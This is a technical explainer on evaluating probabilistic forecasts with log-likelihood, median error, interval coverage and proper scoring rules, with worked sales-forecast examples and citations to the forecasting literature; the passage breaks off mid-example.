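# Scoring probabilistic forecasts: log-likelihood, median error, interval coverage, and comparing models across scales

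## What a probabilistic forecast says and what a score measures

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values of something not yet known, such as tomorrow's wind speed or the number of flu patients entering hospital next week. A point forecast is a single number. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists publish probabilistic forecasts because people who act on a forecast need to know how far off it could be. Once the outcome is known, a score turns the forecast and the outcome into one number, and users rank competing models by those numbers. Three common measures are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the error of the forecast's median, and the coverage of its percentile intervals. They assess different properties of a forecast, so they can rank the same models differently. If two models use different units or divide up the possible outcomes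 differently, their numbers can also be impossible to compare.

### One forecast in five forms

Take a shop owner who forecasts next month's sales. Her best guess is $500,000, and her uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of $100,000. The probabilities she assigns in this way to every possible value make up her predictive distribution. She can deliver it in any of these forms:

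| Form | The sales forecast in that form |
|---|---|
| Density | A bell curve that peaks at $500,000, with a height there of 0.0040 per thousand dollars |
| Cumulative curve | Probability of sales at or below a given value: 16% at $400,000, 50% at $500,000, 84% at $600,000, and so on for every value |
| Quantiles | 5%: $336,000; 25%: $433,000; 50%: $500,000; 75%: $567,000; 95%: $664,000 |
| Bins | Below $400,000: 16%; $400,000 to $500,000: 34%; $500,000 to $600,000: 34%; above $600,000: 16% |
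| Samples | Random draws from the distribution: $512,000, $431,000, $655,000, $478,000, $546,000, and as many more as the user wants |

A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. The 5% quantile here is $336,000, so the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that sales will fall below that figure. The 50% quantile is the median, and she thinks sales are as likely to land above it as below. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, or $336,000 to $664,000, and leaves 5% of the probability on each side. The range "anything below $628,000" also holds 90% of her probability, but it is not central because the other 10% all lies above it.

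The cumulative curve links these forms. It gives the chance of staying below any threshold, and reading it from probabilities to values gives quantiles. Subtracting one cumulative probability from another gives the probability of a bin. For example, if the chance is 50% below $500,000 and 84% below $600,000, it is 34% between them. Because bins can be computed this way, the hubverse, a set of shared standards for teams that pool their forecasts, leaves them off its list of accepted formats. Under its documentation page *Model output*, teams submit means, medians, quantiles, cumulative values, category probabilities or samples. By contrast, Prior Labs documents a prediction model that outputs bins, from which users compute quantiles and intervals.

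Some of these forms lose information. Five quantiles don't specify how the probability is spread between them or beyond the outermost two. Samples are flexible, but describing a distribution well can take a great many of them. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, note that the loss of precision is usually worst in the tails, and give this as the reason forecasters often report quantiles or intervals, as the teams in the COVID-19 forecast hubs did. The form also limits which scores an analyst can compute. Two quantiles are enough to check an interval, but the NLL of a continuous quantity needs a density, which the analyst has to estimate if the forecast arrives as samples.

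The density is the form newcomers misread most often, because its height looks like a probability. The height is probability per unit of the outcome. The chance that sales come to exactly $500,000.00 is practically zero, but a range of values can have a substantial probability, equal to the area under the curve over that range. Near the peak the owner's density is 0.0040 per thousand dollars, so the $10,000 range from $495,000 to $505,000 has a probability of about 10 × 0.0040, or 4%. If she writes the same forecast in millions of dollars, the peak becomes 4.0 per million and the range becomes 0.01 million wide, so the product is still 4%. A density of 4.0 is valid because only the total area has to equal 1. The probability of a bin, which statisticians call probability mass, can never exceed 1 and stays the same in any currency unit, provided the bin's edges are converted too.

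### Scores and honest reports

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. In Gneiting and Raftery's influential work, that number is a reward, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent authors treat it as a penalty. This report does the same, so lower is better, and it reverses the signs of results originally stated as rewards. The exception is coverage, which should match its stated level.

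Some penalties that look sensible reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose the owner only has to state the probability that sales will beat a target of $448,000, and her own distribution puts it at 70%. The outcome is 1 if sales beat the target and 0 if they miss, and her penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the outcome. If she reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 when sales beat the target and 0.7 when they miss, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1 instead, the penalty is 0 when sales beat the target and 1 when they miss, so her expected penalty is only 0.30.

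Squaring the distance removes the temptation. The squared version is the Brier score, after the author who introduced it in 1950 and who was, by Waghmare and Ziegel's account, the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Under it the honest report costs 0.21 on average and the claim of certainty 0.30. For any report r, the owner's expected penalty works out at

0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

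which is smallest at r = 0.7 and nowhere else.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to gain by reporting something other than what she believes. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of someone who reports the distribution P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if every report other than Q does worse. A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the owner is penalized one point whenever the outcome she called more likely fails to happen, and nothing otherwise. If her belief is 70%, any report above 50% has an expected penalty of 0.30. Reporting 0.7 minimizes her expected penalty, but she has no reason to prefer it to 0.51 or 0.99.

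The same problem arises with whole distributions. Rating a forecast by the height of its density at the value that occurred, with higher being better, is improper because a forecaster gains by concentrating probability on the most likely values. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested this score and others on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, which agreed too closely with one another. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13, so the forecasts needed widening by a factor of perhaps 1.55. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a range of factors and found the one that gave the best value of each score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 for four proper scores, but 0.05 for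 the height of the density. It was 0.02 for the probability within one millibar of the outcome, a measure that meteorologists had used in practice. Choosing the spread by either of these last two scores would have narrowed forecasts that were already overconfident to near certainty.

Taking the logarithm of the density before averaging fixes this problem. The negative of that average is the NLL, which is strictly proper.

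### Calibration and sharpness

A good predictive distribution is calibrated and sharp. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the months when the owner gives a 70% chance of beating the target, sales should beat it about 70% of the time. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) extends this to whole distributions, calling a forecast calibrated if nobody can tell the outcome apart from a random draw from the forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated the distribution is. The owner's central 90% interval is $328,000 wide, so a rival whose interval is $200,000 wide is sharper. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, but checking calibration also requires the outcomes.

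*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out the aim of making predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Without calibration, a sharp forecast is overconfident, but a calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless if its distribution is too wide.

They illustrated the point with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number, also with a variance of 1. The first number represents today's weather map. An "ideal" forecaster sees it and reports the exact distribution from which the outcome will be drawn. A "climatological" forecaster doesn't see it and always reports the long-run distribution, which is centred on zero with a variance of 2. The ideal forecaster's 90%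 intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%, so coverage cannot distinguish them. The ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. The NLL, which depends on sharpness as well as calibration, was 1.41 for the ideal forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological one.

The climatological forecaster has made no mistake, given how little information she used. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, therefore add "on the basis of the available information" to the aim of being as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that pursuing this aim leads to the ideal forecast, but they also constructed cases in which a forecaster passes the usual test of calibration and is sharper than the ideal forecaster, so calibration in that sense is too weak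 to guarantee the result. The aim has still held up well as practical guidance, and proper scores let forecasters pursue both calibration and sharpness with one number.

### Why scores need many outcomes

Suppose next month's sales are $650,000, and the owner had forecast about a one-in-fifteen chance of sales that high or higher. Her forecast may have been poor, or this may have been the one month in fifteen. A forecast is a distribution, but we observe only a single outcome, never the true distribution it came from. A rival who predicted $640,000, give or take $20,000, looks very accurate this month but may have been lucky.

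Propriety is a statement about expected scores, so it does not help in judging a single case. Suppose the probability of beating the $448,000 target is 70% every month. The honest owner forecasts 70%, and a bluffer always forecasts a 100% chance of beating it. When sales beat the target, the bluffer's Brier penalty is 0 and the owner's is 0.09, so the bluffer wins seven months in ten. In the other three, his penalty is 1 and hers is 0.49. Over those ten months, her penalties total 2.1 and his total 3.0. A judge who looked at one month would have a 70% chance of picking the bluffer, but adding up twelve independent months would reduce that chance to about 9%.

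Evaluators therefore average each forecaster's scores over many cases and prefer the lower average. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that the cases have to be the same for everyone, because some situations are harder to predict than others. For example, Gneiting and colleagues compared methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead for an energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The standard method fitted a statistical model to past measurements at the site, and a newer one also used data from nearby weather towers. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score in the units of the outcome, here metres per second. The newer method had a lower average than the standard one in all seven months, which would happen with a probability of only 1 in 128 if the two were equally good. Yet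 its October average of 1.08 was worse than the standard method's June average of 1.02, because October was harder to predict. Anyone who had tested the newer method in October and the standard one in June would have chosen the wrong method.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of outcomes, so it matters what each measure depends on. The NLL depends only on the density, or the probability, that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. Median error is the distance between the forecast's median and the outcome, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, regardless of how wide the intervals are or how far outside them the misses lie.

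## Negative log-likelihood

To compute the NLL of a forecast, take the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, take its logarithm and change the sign:

NLL = −log p(outcome)

The shop owner gave a 34% chance to sales between $500,000 and $600,000. If sales fall in that range, her NLL is −ln 0.34 = 1.08 nats, or 1.56 bits with base-2 logarithms. If sales exceed $600,000, which she gave a 16% chance, her NLL is 1.83 nats. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1 gets an NLL of 0, the best possible score. NLL grows without limit as the probability given to the outcome approaches 0.

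For a continuous quantity, the NLL uses the probability density instead of the probability. Sales of exactly $560,000 have a density of 0.0033 per thousand dollars under the owner's bell curve, so her NLL is 5.70 nats. Densities can exceed 1, so this NLL can be negative. The same forecast written in millions of dollars scores −1.20, because changing the unit shifts every density NLL by a constant.

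*Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* (Jewson, 2018) defines the likelihood as the probability of the observations given the forecast. If cases are independent, the likelihood is a product of one probability per case, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. NLL reverses the sign, so the model with the lowest total NLL gave the observed data the highest probability. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood therefore minimizes its NLL.

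I. J. Good proposed the score in 1952. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, say his was the first application to weather forecasting they know of, and that he wanted the UK Met Office's funding to vary with the score. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, introduced it to meteorologists as "ignorance" and gave it two concrete interpretations.

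The NLL in bits can be read as the length of a message. Suppose two people share a forecast and agree on a code that gives likelier outcomes shorter codewords. The most efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so the NLL is the length of the message that tells the second person what happened. A difference in NLL can also be read as a betting return. Suppose a bookmaker treats the owner's sales target as a coin toss and pays double on either side, while the true chance of beating it is 70%, as she forecasts. If she splits all her money 70–30 between the two sides every month, it grows in the long run by a factor of 2 to the power of the gap per bet, where the gap is the bookmaker's expected NLL minus hers. Here the gap is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits, so her money grows by about 8.6% per bet.

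### Why honest reports minimize the expected score

Let Q be the distribution that the outcome follows, with probability qᵢ for outcome i, and let P be the forecast, with probabilities pᵢ. Outcome i occurs with probability qᵢ and then costs −ln pᵢ, so the expected NLL is

S(P, Q) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ splits it in two:

S(P, Q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum is the entropy of Q, which measures the outcome's inherent uncertainty. It doesn't contain P, so no forecaster can change it. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P, the extra expected loss from forecasting P when the outcome follows Q.

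The divergence is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = pᵢ/qᵢ, for outcomes that can all occur, gives

Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ (pᵢ / qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ for every outcome. The NLL is therefore strictly proper. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of the sums, and it also works if Q is only what the forecaster believes. As Bröcker and Smith stress, propriety is a property of the formula, so it does not require a "true" distribution to exist.

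The owner's 70% belief has an entropy of 0.611 nats, which is her expected NLL if she reports 70%. Her expected NLL rises to 0.765 if she reports 90% and to 0.693 if she reports 50%. Both reports are off by 20 percentage points, but the overconfident one adds 0.154 nats and the cautious one adds 0.082. Both would worsen her expected Brier score by the same amount. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when there are two outcomes and two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to even odds has the lower expected NLL.

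### What a difference in NLL means

An NLL of 1.41 can belong to a perfect forecaster or a poor one, depending on the entropy, and in practice nobody knows the entropy. Roulston and Smith conclude that there is no way to tell when a model has become perfect. For two forecasts P₁ and P₂ of the same outcomes, however, the entropy cancels:

S(P₁, Q) − S(P₂, Q) = KL(Q, P₁) − KL(Q, P₂)

where KL(Q, P) is the divergence from Q to P. The difference tells us which forecast is closer to the truth, and by how much, even though both distances are unknown.

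The entropy is rarely known, but in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery it is 1.419 nats. The ideal forecaster's NLL of 1.41 was therefore about as low as an average can be expected to go. The climatological forecaster's NLL should in theory be higher by half of ln 2, or 0.347 nats, close to the gap of 0.34 they found. Raising e to the power of the gap gives the geometric average of the density ratios, so the ideal forecaster gave the outcomes about 1.4 times as much density as the climatological forecaster did.

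We can interpret a model's NLL without knowing the entropy by comparing it with the score of a simple reference forecast. Roulston and Smith suggest dividing the outcomes into n categories that were equally common in the past. A forecaster who knows only the historical record then scores log₂ n bits every time, and Roulston and Smith divide the model's NLL by that number. If the ratio is above 1, users would have been better off with the historical record. They call such a forecast "worse than useless", and it typically results from a narrow distribution in the wrong place.

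### Width and error in a normal forecast

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the NLL of an outcome y in nats is

NLL = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term is a constant, 0.919. The second increases with the width of the forecast, whatever the outcome. The third increases with the error, measured in units of the stated standard deviation, so it shrinks as the forecast widens. The table gives the NLL of three forecasts centred on $500,000, computed in thousands of dollars.

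| Stated standard deviation | Sales of $500,000 | Sales of $600,000 | Sales of $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 4.83 | 6.83 | 22.83 |
| $100,000 | 5.52 | 6.02 | 10.02 |
| $200,000 | 6.22 | 6.34 | 7.34 |

Doubling the width adds 0.69 nats to the width term of the NLL. Halving the width quadruples the error term, so a narrow forecast scores slightly better when it is right and much worse when it is far off. If two models use the same standard deviation in every case, the width term cancels and, as Jewson shows, the NLL ranks them exactly as their mean squared errors do.

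Now suppose that outcomes really follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ₀ and that the forecaster has its centre right but states σ = kσ₀. The average squared error is σ₀², so her expected NLL is ½ ln(2π) + ln(kσ₀) + 1/(2k²). A perfect forecaster's is ½ ln(2π) + ln σ₀ + ½. Subtracting gives the expected cost of the wrong width:

excess = ln k + (1/k² − 1)/2

| Stated width ÷ true width (k) | Expected excess, in nats |
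|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.807 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 1.81 |

Small errors in the stated width carry almost no penalty in either direction. Stating half the true width is penalized about two and a half times as much as stating double, and stating a tenth is penalized 26 times as much as stating ten times the true width. If k is the ratio of stated to true width, the penalty for excess width grows only with the logarithm of k, while the penalty for overconfidence grows with 1/k².

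A biased forecast should be wider than an unbiased one. If the centre is off by b, the average squared error becomes σ₀² + b², and Roulston and Smith show that this sum is the best variance to state. Suppose the true standard deviation of sales is $100,000 and the owner's centre is $100,000 too low. If she states a standard deviation of $100,000, her expected excess is 0.5 nats, and if she states $141,000, it is 0.347. Removing the bias would reduce the excess further, since a less biased forecast has a lower NLL at any given width.

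Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives a simulated example in which the forecast's width matters far more than its centre. He generated data whose average and spread both changed with an input, then fitted three models to 20 observations. The first kept both average and spread constant, the second let only the average change, and the third let both change. He tested them on 2,000 new observations with the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which for normal forecasts is twice the NLL minus a constant. After conversion to NLL, the second model scored 1.66 nats worse than the third, although its mean squared error was only 6% higher. On the original 20 observations, the third model's NLL was 0.03 nats lower than that of the true distribution, because its parameters had adapted to chance features of that sample. On the new data, it was 0.21 nats higher. Computing the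 NLL on the data used for fitting therefore makes a model look better than it is.

### Only the density at the outcome counts

The NLL is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability or density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If two sales forecasts each gave 10% to the bin in which sales landed, their NLLs are identical, even if one put the remaining 90% in the neighbouring bins and the other put it at the far end of the range.

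With more than two possible outcomes, the NLL is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends only on the probability given to what happened. To see why, suppose the penalty is a smooth function s(p) of that probability. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, …, qₘ chooses p₁, …, pₘ, which must add up to 1, to minimize Σ qᵢ s(pᵢ). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot reduce the expected penalty, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. Propriety requires the minimum to be at pᵢ = qᵢ, so q s′(q) has the same value for all probabilities that can occur together in one distribution. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities below 1 can each occur alongside a third, sufficiently small one, so the value is the same for all probabilities below 1. If we call this value −a, then s′(q) = −a/q, and s(q) = −a ln q plus a constant.

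With only two outcomes, the condition relates q only to 1 − q, and other rules such as the Brier score also satisfy it. For this reason, *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the theorem for more than two outcomes. The result for continuous quantities is usually attributed to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. According to McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill had already proved the version for categories, and the smoothness assumption is unnecessary. The result does depend on a strict definition of locality, because Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, describe a family of proper scores that also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

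Researchers disagree about whether a score should be local. Bernardo held that in judging a scientist's final conclusions, only the probability placed on a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate", objecting that the NLL gives no credit for high probabilities on values close to the outcome. They note that atmospheric scientists have designed scores that do. Bröcker and Smith are sympathetic to locality but list reasons to depart from it. An analyst may already know that a sensible density is smooth and want to penalize jagged ones, or the recorded outcome may contain measurement error.

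*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues for local scores over the CRPS. Its example is a forecast with two separate humps. The CRPS gives this forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the median, which lies between the humps, where the forecast put zero density. This can't happen under a local score, because the forecast that gave the outcome more density always scores better.

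The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the question, because other scores have theorems of their own. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derived the quadratic score, of which the Brier score is a case, from four other desirable properties. The objection about near misses is weaker for an average than for a single case. Over many cases, outcomes fall across the whole distribution, so a forecaster who puts too little density near the likely values will score worse when outcomes fall there. The objection is serious when there are few cases or when the user values closeness itself.

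### Outcomes that had almost no probability

The negative log-likelihood is 4.6 nats for an outcome with a forecast probability of 1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. A single case can therefore decide which forecaster has the better average. Suppose two forecasters predict 100 outcomes with the same centres, one stating a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1.5. In 99 cases the average squared error is 1, so the narrow forecaster leads by 0.128 nats per case, or 12.6 in total. The last outcome lies 10 units from the centre. It adds 27.4 nats more to the narrow forecaster's total than to the wide one's, so the narrow forecaster finishes 0.147 nats per case behind. In Lindgren's simulation, a few observations likewise accounted for most of the constant model's penalty.

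This severity is reasonable. An error of 10 standard deviations should practically never occur under the narrow forecast, so a single one is strong evidence that the forecast was wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. An insurer who prices a flood at one in ten thousand when the true probability is one in a hundred could go bankrupt. If the flood occurs, the lower estimate receives a logarithmic penalty 4.6 nats larger than the higher one, but a Brier penalty only 0.02 larger on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithmic penalty is infinite when the forecast gave the outcome zero probability, and a gambler who had divided all her money in proportion to the forecast would then lose all of it.

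Such a severe penalty is harder to defend if the outcome is a recording error, or if the forecaster did not mean the far tail of her bell curve to be taken literally. A forecast of zero may also come from counting. If none of 50 runs of a weather model produces frost, the raw forecast is 0%, although 50 runs are not enough to rule out frost. Roulston and Smith say that forecasters should replace such zeros with small probabilities. Their simple method adds one fictitious run and divides it equally among the possible outcomes, so frost gets 0.5/51, or about 1%.

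The usual remedies are to set a minimum probability, mix the forecast with a broad distribution, or use heavier tails. A forecaster can do any of these before submitting and the NLL stays strictly proper, because the scoring rule hasn't changed. But if an evaluator adjusts everyone's forecasts after submission, that amounts to a new scoring rule, which may be improper.

A floor on probabilities can make a false claim of certainty the better strategy. With a floor of 1%, the evaluator scores any smaller probability as if it were 1%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance expects a penalty of 0.098 nats if she reports 2%. If she reports 0%, her penalty is 4.6 nats when the event occurs and zero when it doesn't, so she expects a penalty of 0.092 nats.

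A forecaster can guard against very large losses by reporting the mixture (1 − ε)P + εU instead of P, where U is a broad distribution such as the historical record and ε is a small weight. With ε at 1%, mixing adds at most about 0.01 nats to the loss in any case, and it caps the loss wherever U has reasonable density. If the evaluator does the mixing instead, forecasters gain by exaggerating so that the mixture matches what they believe. For example, with ε at 10% and U at 50%, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance should report 72.2%.

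The forecast should also have heavier tails. Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom resembles a bell curve but gives far more probability to extreme values. For an outcome 10 units from the centre, its NLL is 9.1 nats, against 50.9 for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At the centre, its NLL is only 0.06 nats higher than the bell curve's. Whether heavier tails improve the average NLL depends on how often extreme outcomes occur, and can be tested on new data.

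Dropping the worst cases before averaging, or taking the median NLL, has the same defect as the evaluator's floor. It rewards forecasters who assign rare events a probability at or near zero.

### Comparing two models case by case

Suppose model A has an average NLL 0.08 nats higher than model B's over 100 cases. To find out whether this could be luck, subtract the two scores within each case, dᵢ = NLL(A)ᵢ − NLL(B)ᵢ, and take the mean d̄. Its standard error is

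SE = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Lindgren recommends these paired differences because both models are scored on the same outcomes. A surprising outcome raises both scores, and subtraction removes the shared part. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat and the correlation between the two sets is 0.95, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.32. The standard error is then 0.032, so the gap of 0.08 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. An analyst who treated the two sets of scores as independent would get a standard error of 0.141 and see no evidence of a difference.

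Paired differences also show when a result depends on a single case. In the example of the narrow and wide forecasters, the wide one scored better by 0.147 nats per case, but the outlier raises the standard error of the difference to about 0.28, so the ranking is uncertain. Even this standard error is only a rough guide, because one value dominates the sum. A plot of the individual differences is more informative, and it can also show that one model is better in some regions and worse in others, which an average hides.

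The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Forecasts of successive days or months rarely are, because a model that misjudges one week of a heatwave will probably misjudge the next. In that situation, 100 cases hold less information than 100 independent ones. *Forecasts Comparison*, a blog post on the subject, describes how this dependence inflates the variance of the average difference beyond what the ordinary formula suggests. The standard correction is the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It keeps the mean difference d̄ but replaces its estimated variance with

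(1/n)(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. Analysts cut the sum off after a few terms or give the later ones less weight. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance triples and the standard error grows by a factor of 1.73. The gap of 0.08 nats is then only about 1.5 standard errors from zero and no longer convincing.

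The correction also has weaknesses. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that the estimated variance is frequently negative, and so unusable, for forecasts several steps ahead in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that the test can miss real differences if one model's advantage changes over time, because the change inflates the estimated variance. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, adds that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. A significant result favours the forecasts that one model issued over the period tested, since the same model fitted to other data would have issued different ones.

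### When the forecast arrives as samples or quantiles

Analysts commonly estimate the density for the NLL by placing a small bell curve on each sample and averaging the curves. The score depends on the width they choose for these curves, called the bandwidth. Take the owner's five samples, $431,000, $478,000, $512,000, $546,000 and $655,000, and suppose sales are $600,000. A bandwidth of $20,000 gives an NLL of 8.54 nats, $50,000 gives 6.12 and $100,000 gives 6.00. Her actual bell curve gives 6.02. If sales are $500,000 instead, the narrowest bandwidth does best, with 5.15 against 5.76 for the widest. At $600,000, the narrowest and widest bandwidths differ by 2.5 nats for the same forecast, which is several times the expected increase in NLL from halving or doubling the width of a normal forecast.

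Roulston and Smith describe a method without a bandwidth. They sort the N samples, give each of the N + 1 gaps the same probability, and spread it evenly within the gap. But the analyst has to assume an end point for each of the two outer gaps. Suppose sales come to $700,000, above all five samples. The NLL is 6.77 nats if the assumed maximum is $800,000 and 9.00 nats if it is $2 million.

Quantiles have the same problem in the tails. The owner put 5% of her probability above her 95% quantile of $664,000. For sales of $800,000, a normal tail gives 10.02 nats, and spreading the 5% evenly up to $1 million gives 8.81. The choice of how to spread the probability matters less between the quantiles. At $600,000, spreading it evenly between the 75% and 95% quantiles gives 6.18, close to the exact 6.02.

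An NLL computed this way scores the forecast and the smoothing together. Two models are comparable only if the analyst smooths both in the same way and fixes the method before seeing the outcomes. More samples reduce the dependence on bandwidth where the samples are dense, but the tails remain sparsely sampled, and the largest penalties arise there. Lindgren used an alternative, the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which depends only on the samples' mean and variance. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean and variance score the same whatever their shapes. Waghmare and Ziegel point to another option, the CRPS, which an analyst can compute from samples without a density.

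## Median error and the scores that extend it to the whole distribution

If sales come to $560,000, the shop owner's median forecast of $500,000 is off by $60,000. Unlike the NLL, this error doesn't require a density and is in dollars, so it is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything in the forecast except the median. The quantile loss, the interval score and the CRPS are also in dollars, and they extend the scoring to the rest of the distribution.

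### Two meanings of "median error"

An evaluator usually averages the errors of a forecaster's medians over many cases. But "median error" can also mean the middle value in a list of errors, as in *median_absolute_error*, a function in the time series library aeon. The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose two forecasters predict seven months of sales. In May, roadworks announced in advance kept customers away, and only forecaster B had allowed for them.

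| Month | Error of A's median | Error of B's median |
|---|---|---|
| January | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| February | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| March | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| April | $25,000 | $55,000 |
| May | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| June | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| July | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| **Mean of the errors** | **$76,000** | **$45,000** |
| **Median of the errors** | **$25,000** | **$45,000** |

By median error, A looks almost twice as accurate as B. A's median error would still be $25,000 even if its error in May had been $4 million. Among seven errors, three can be arbitrarily large without pushing the median above the largest of the other four.

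Some researchers want this insensitivity. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series, with protection against outliers as one of their criteria. To choose the most accurate method, they recommended the median of percentage errors, or of errors relative to a simple baseline when few series are available. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, report that Fildes also recommended the median percentage error. The median makes sense if the extreme errors come from faulty data or a few unusual series, but it makes little sense for a shop that loses money whenever a month's forecast is far off.

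Taking the median over cases also changes a forecaster's best report to the midpoint of the shortest range that has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. This midpoint differs from her median if the distribution is skewed. From here on, "median error" means the error of the forecast's median, averaged over cases.

### The best single number depends on the score

Let Y be the outcome, F its cumulative curve and x the number a forecaster reports. If she raises x by a small amount d, her absolute error grows by d when the outcome lies below x and shrinks by d when it lies above. Her expected error therefore changes by

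d·F(x) − d·(1 − F(x)) = d·(2F(x) − 1)

The change is negative when F(x) is below ½ and positive when F(x) is above ½, so expected absolute error is smallest at the median, where F(x) = ½.

For squared error, write μ for the mean of Y. Then

E(Y − x)² = E(Y − μ)² + (μ − x)²

because the cross term, 2(μ − x)·E(Y − μ), is zero. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest at x = μ. The best report under squared error is the mean.

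Percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome. The argument for absolute error still applies, but with each outcome y weighted by 1/y. The best report is therefore the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. This weighting shifts probability towards small values, so for a positive, skewed quantity the best report lies below the median of f, often far below. If the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best report is 37% of the median of f, while the mean is 165% of it.

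Suppose the owner's repair bill next month is equally likely to be $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $8,000 or $25,000. The median is $4,000 and the mean is $8,000.

| Report | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7,000 | $11,270 | 62% |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $9,700 | 107% |
| $8,000 | $6,800 | $8,830 | 234% |

A different report does best under each score, although all three reports come from the same correct distribution. The smallest possible bill is the best report under percentage error, because a forecast of $1,000 is never off by more than 96%, but a forecast of $8,000 is off by 700% if the bill is $1,000. An owner who budgets for the whole year needs the mean, and she would probably set aside too little if she chose her forecaster by absolute or percentage error.

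*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed that a mismatched score can even favour a forecaster who knows nothing. The paper simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose daily value was the square of a normal variable with a mean of zero and a variance that changed daily and averaged 1. A "statistician" knew each day's variance and reported the true mean. A "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" reported 5.

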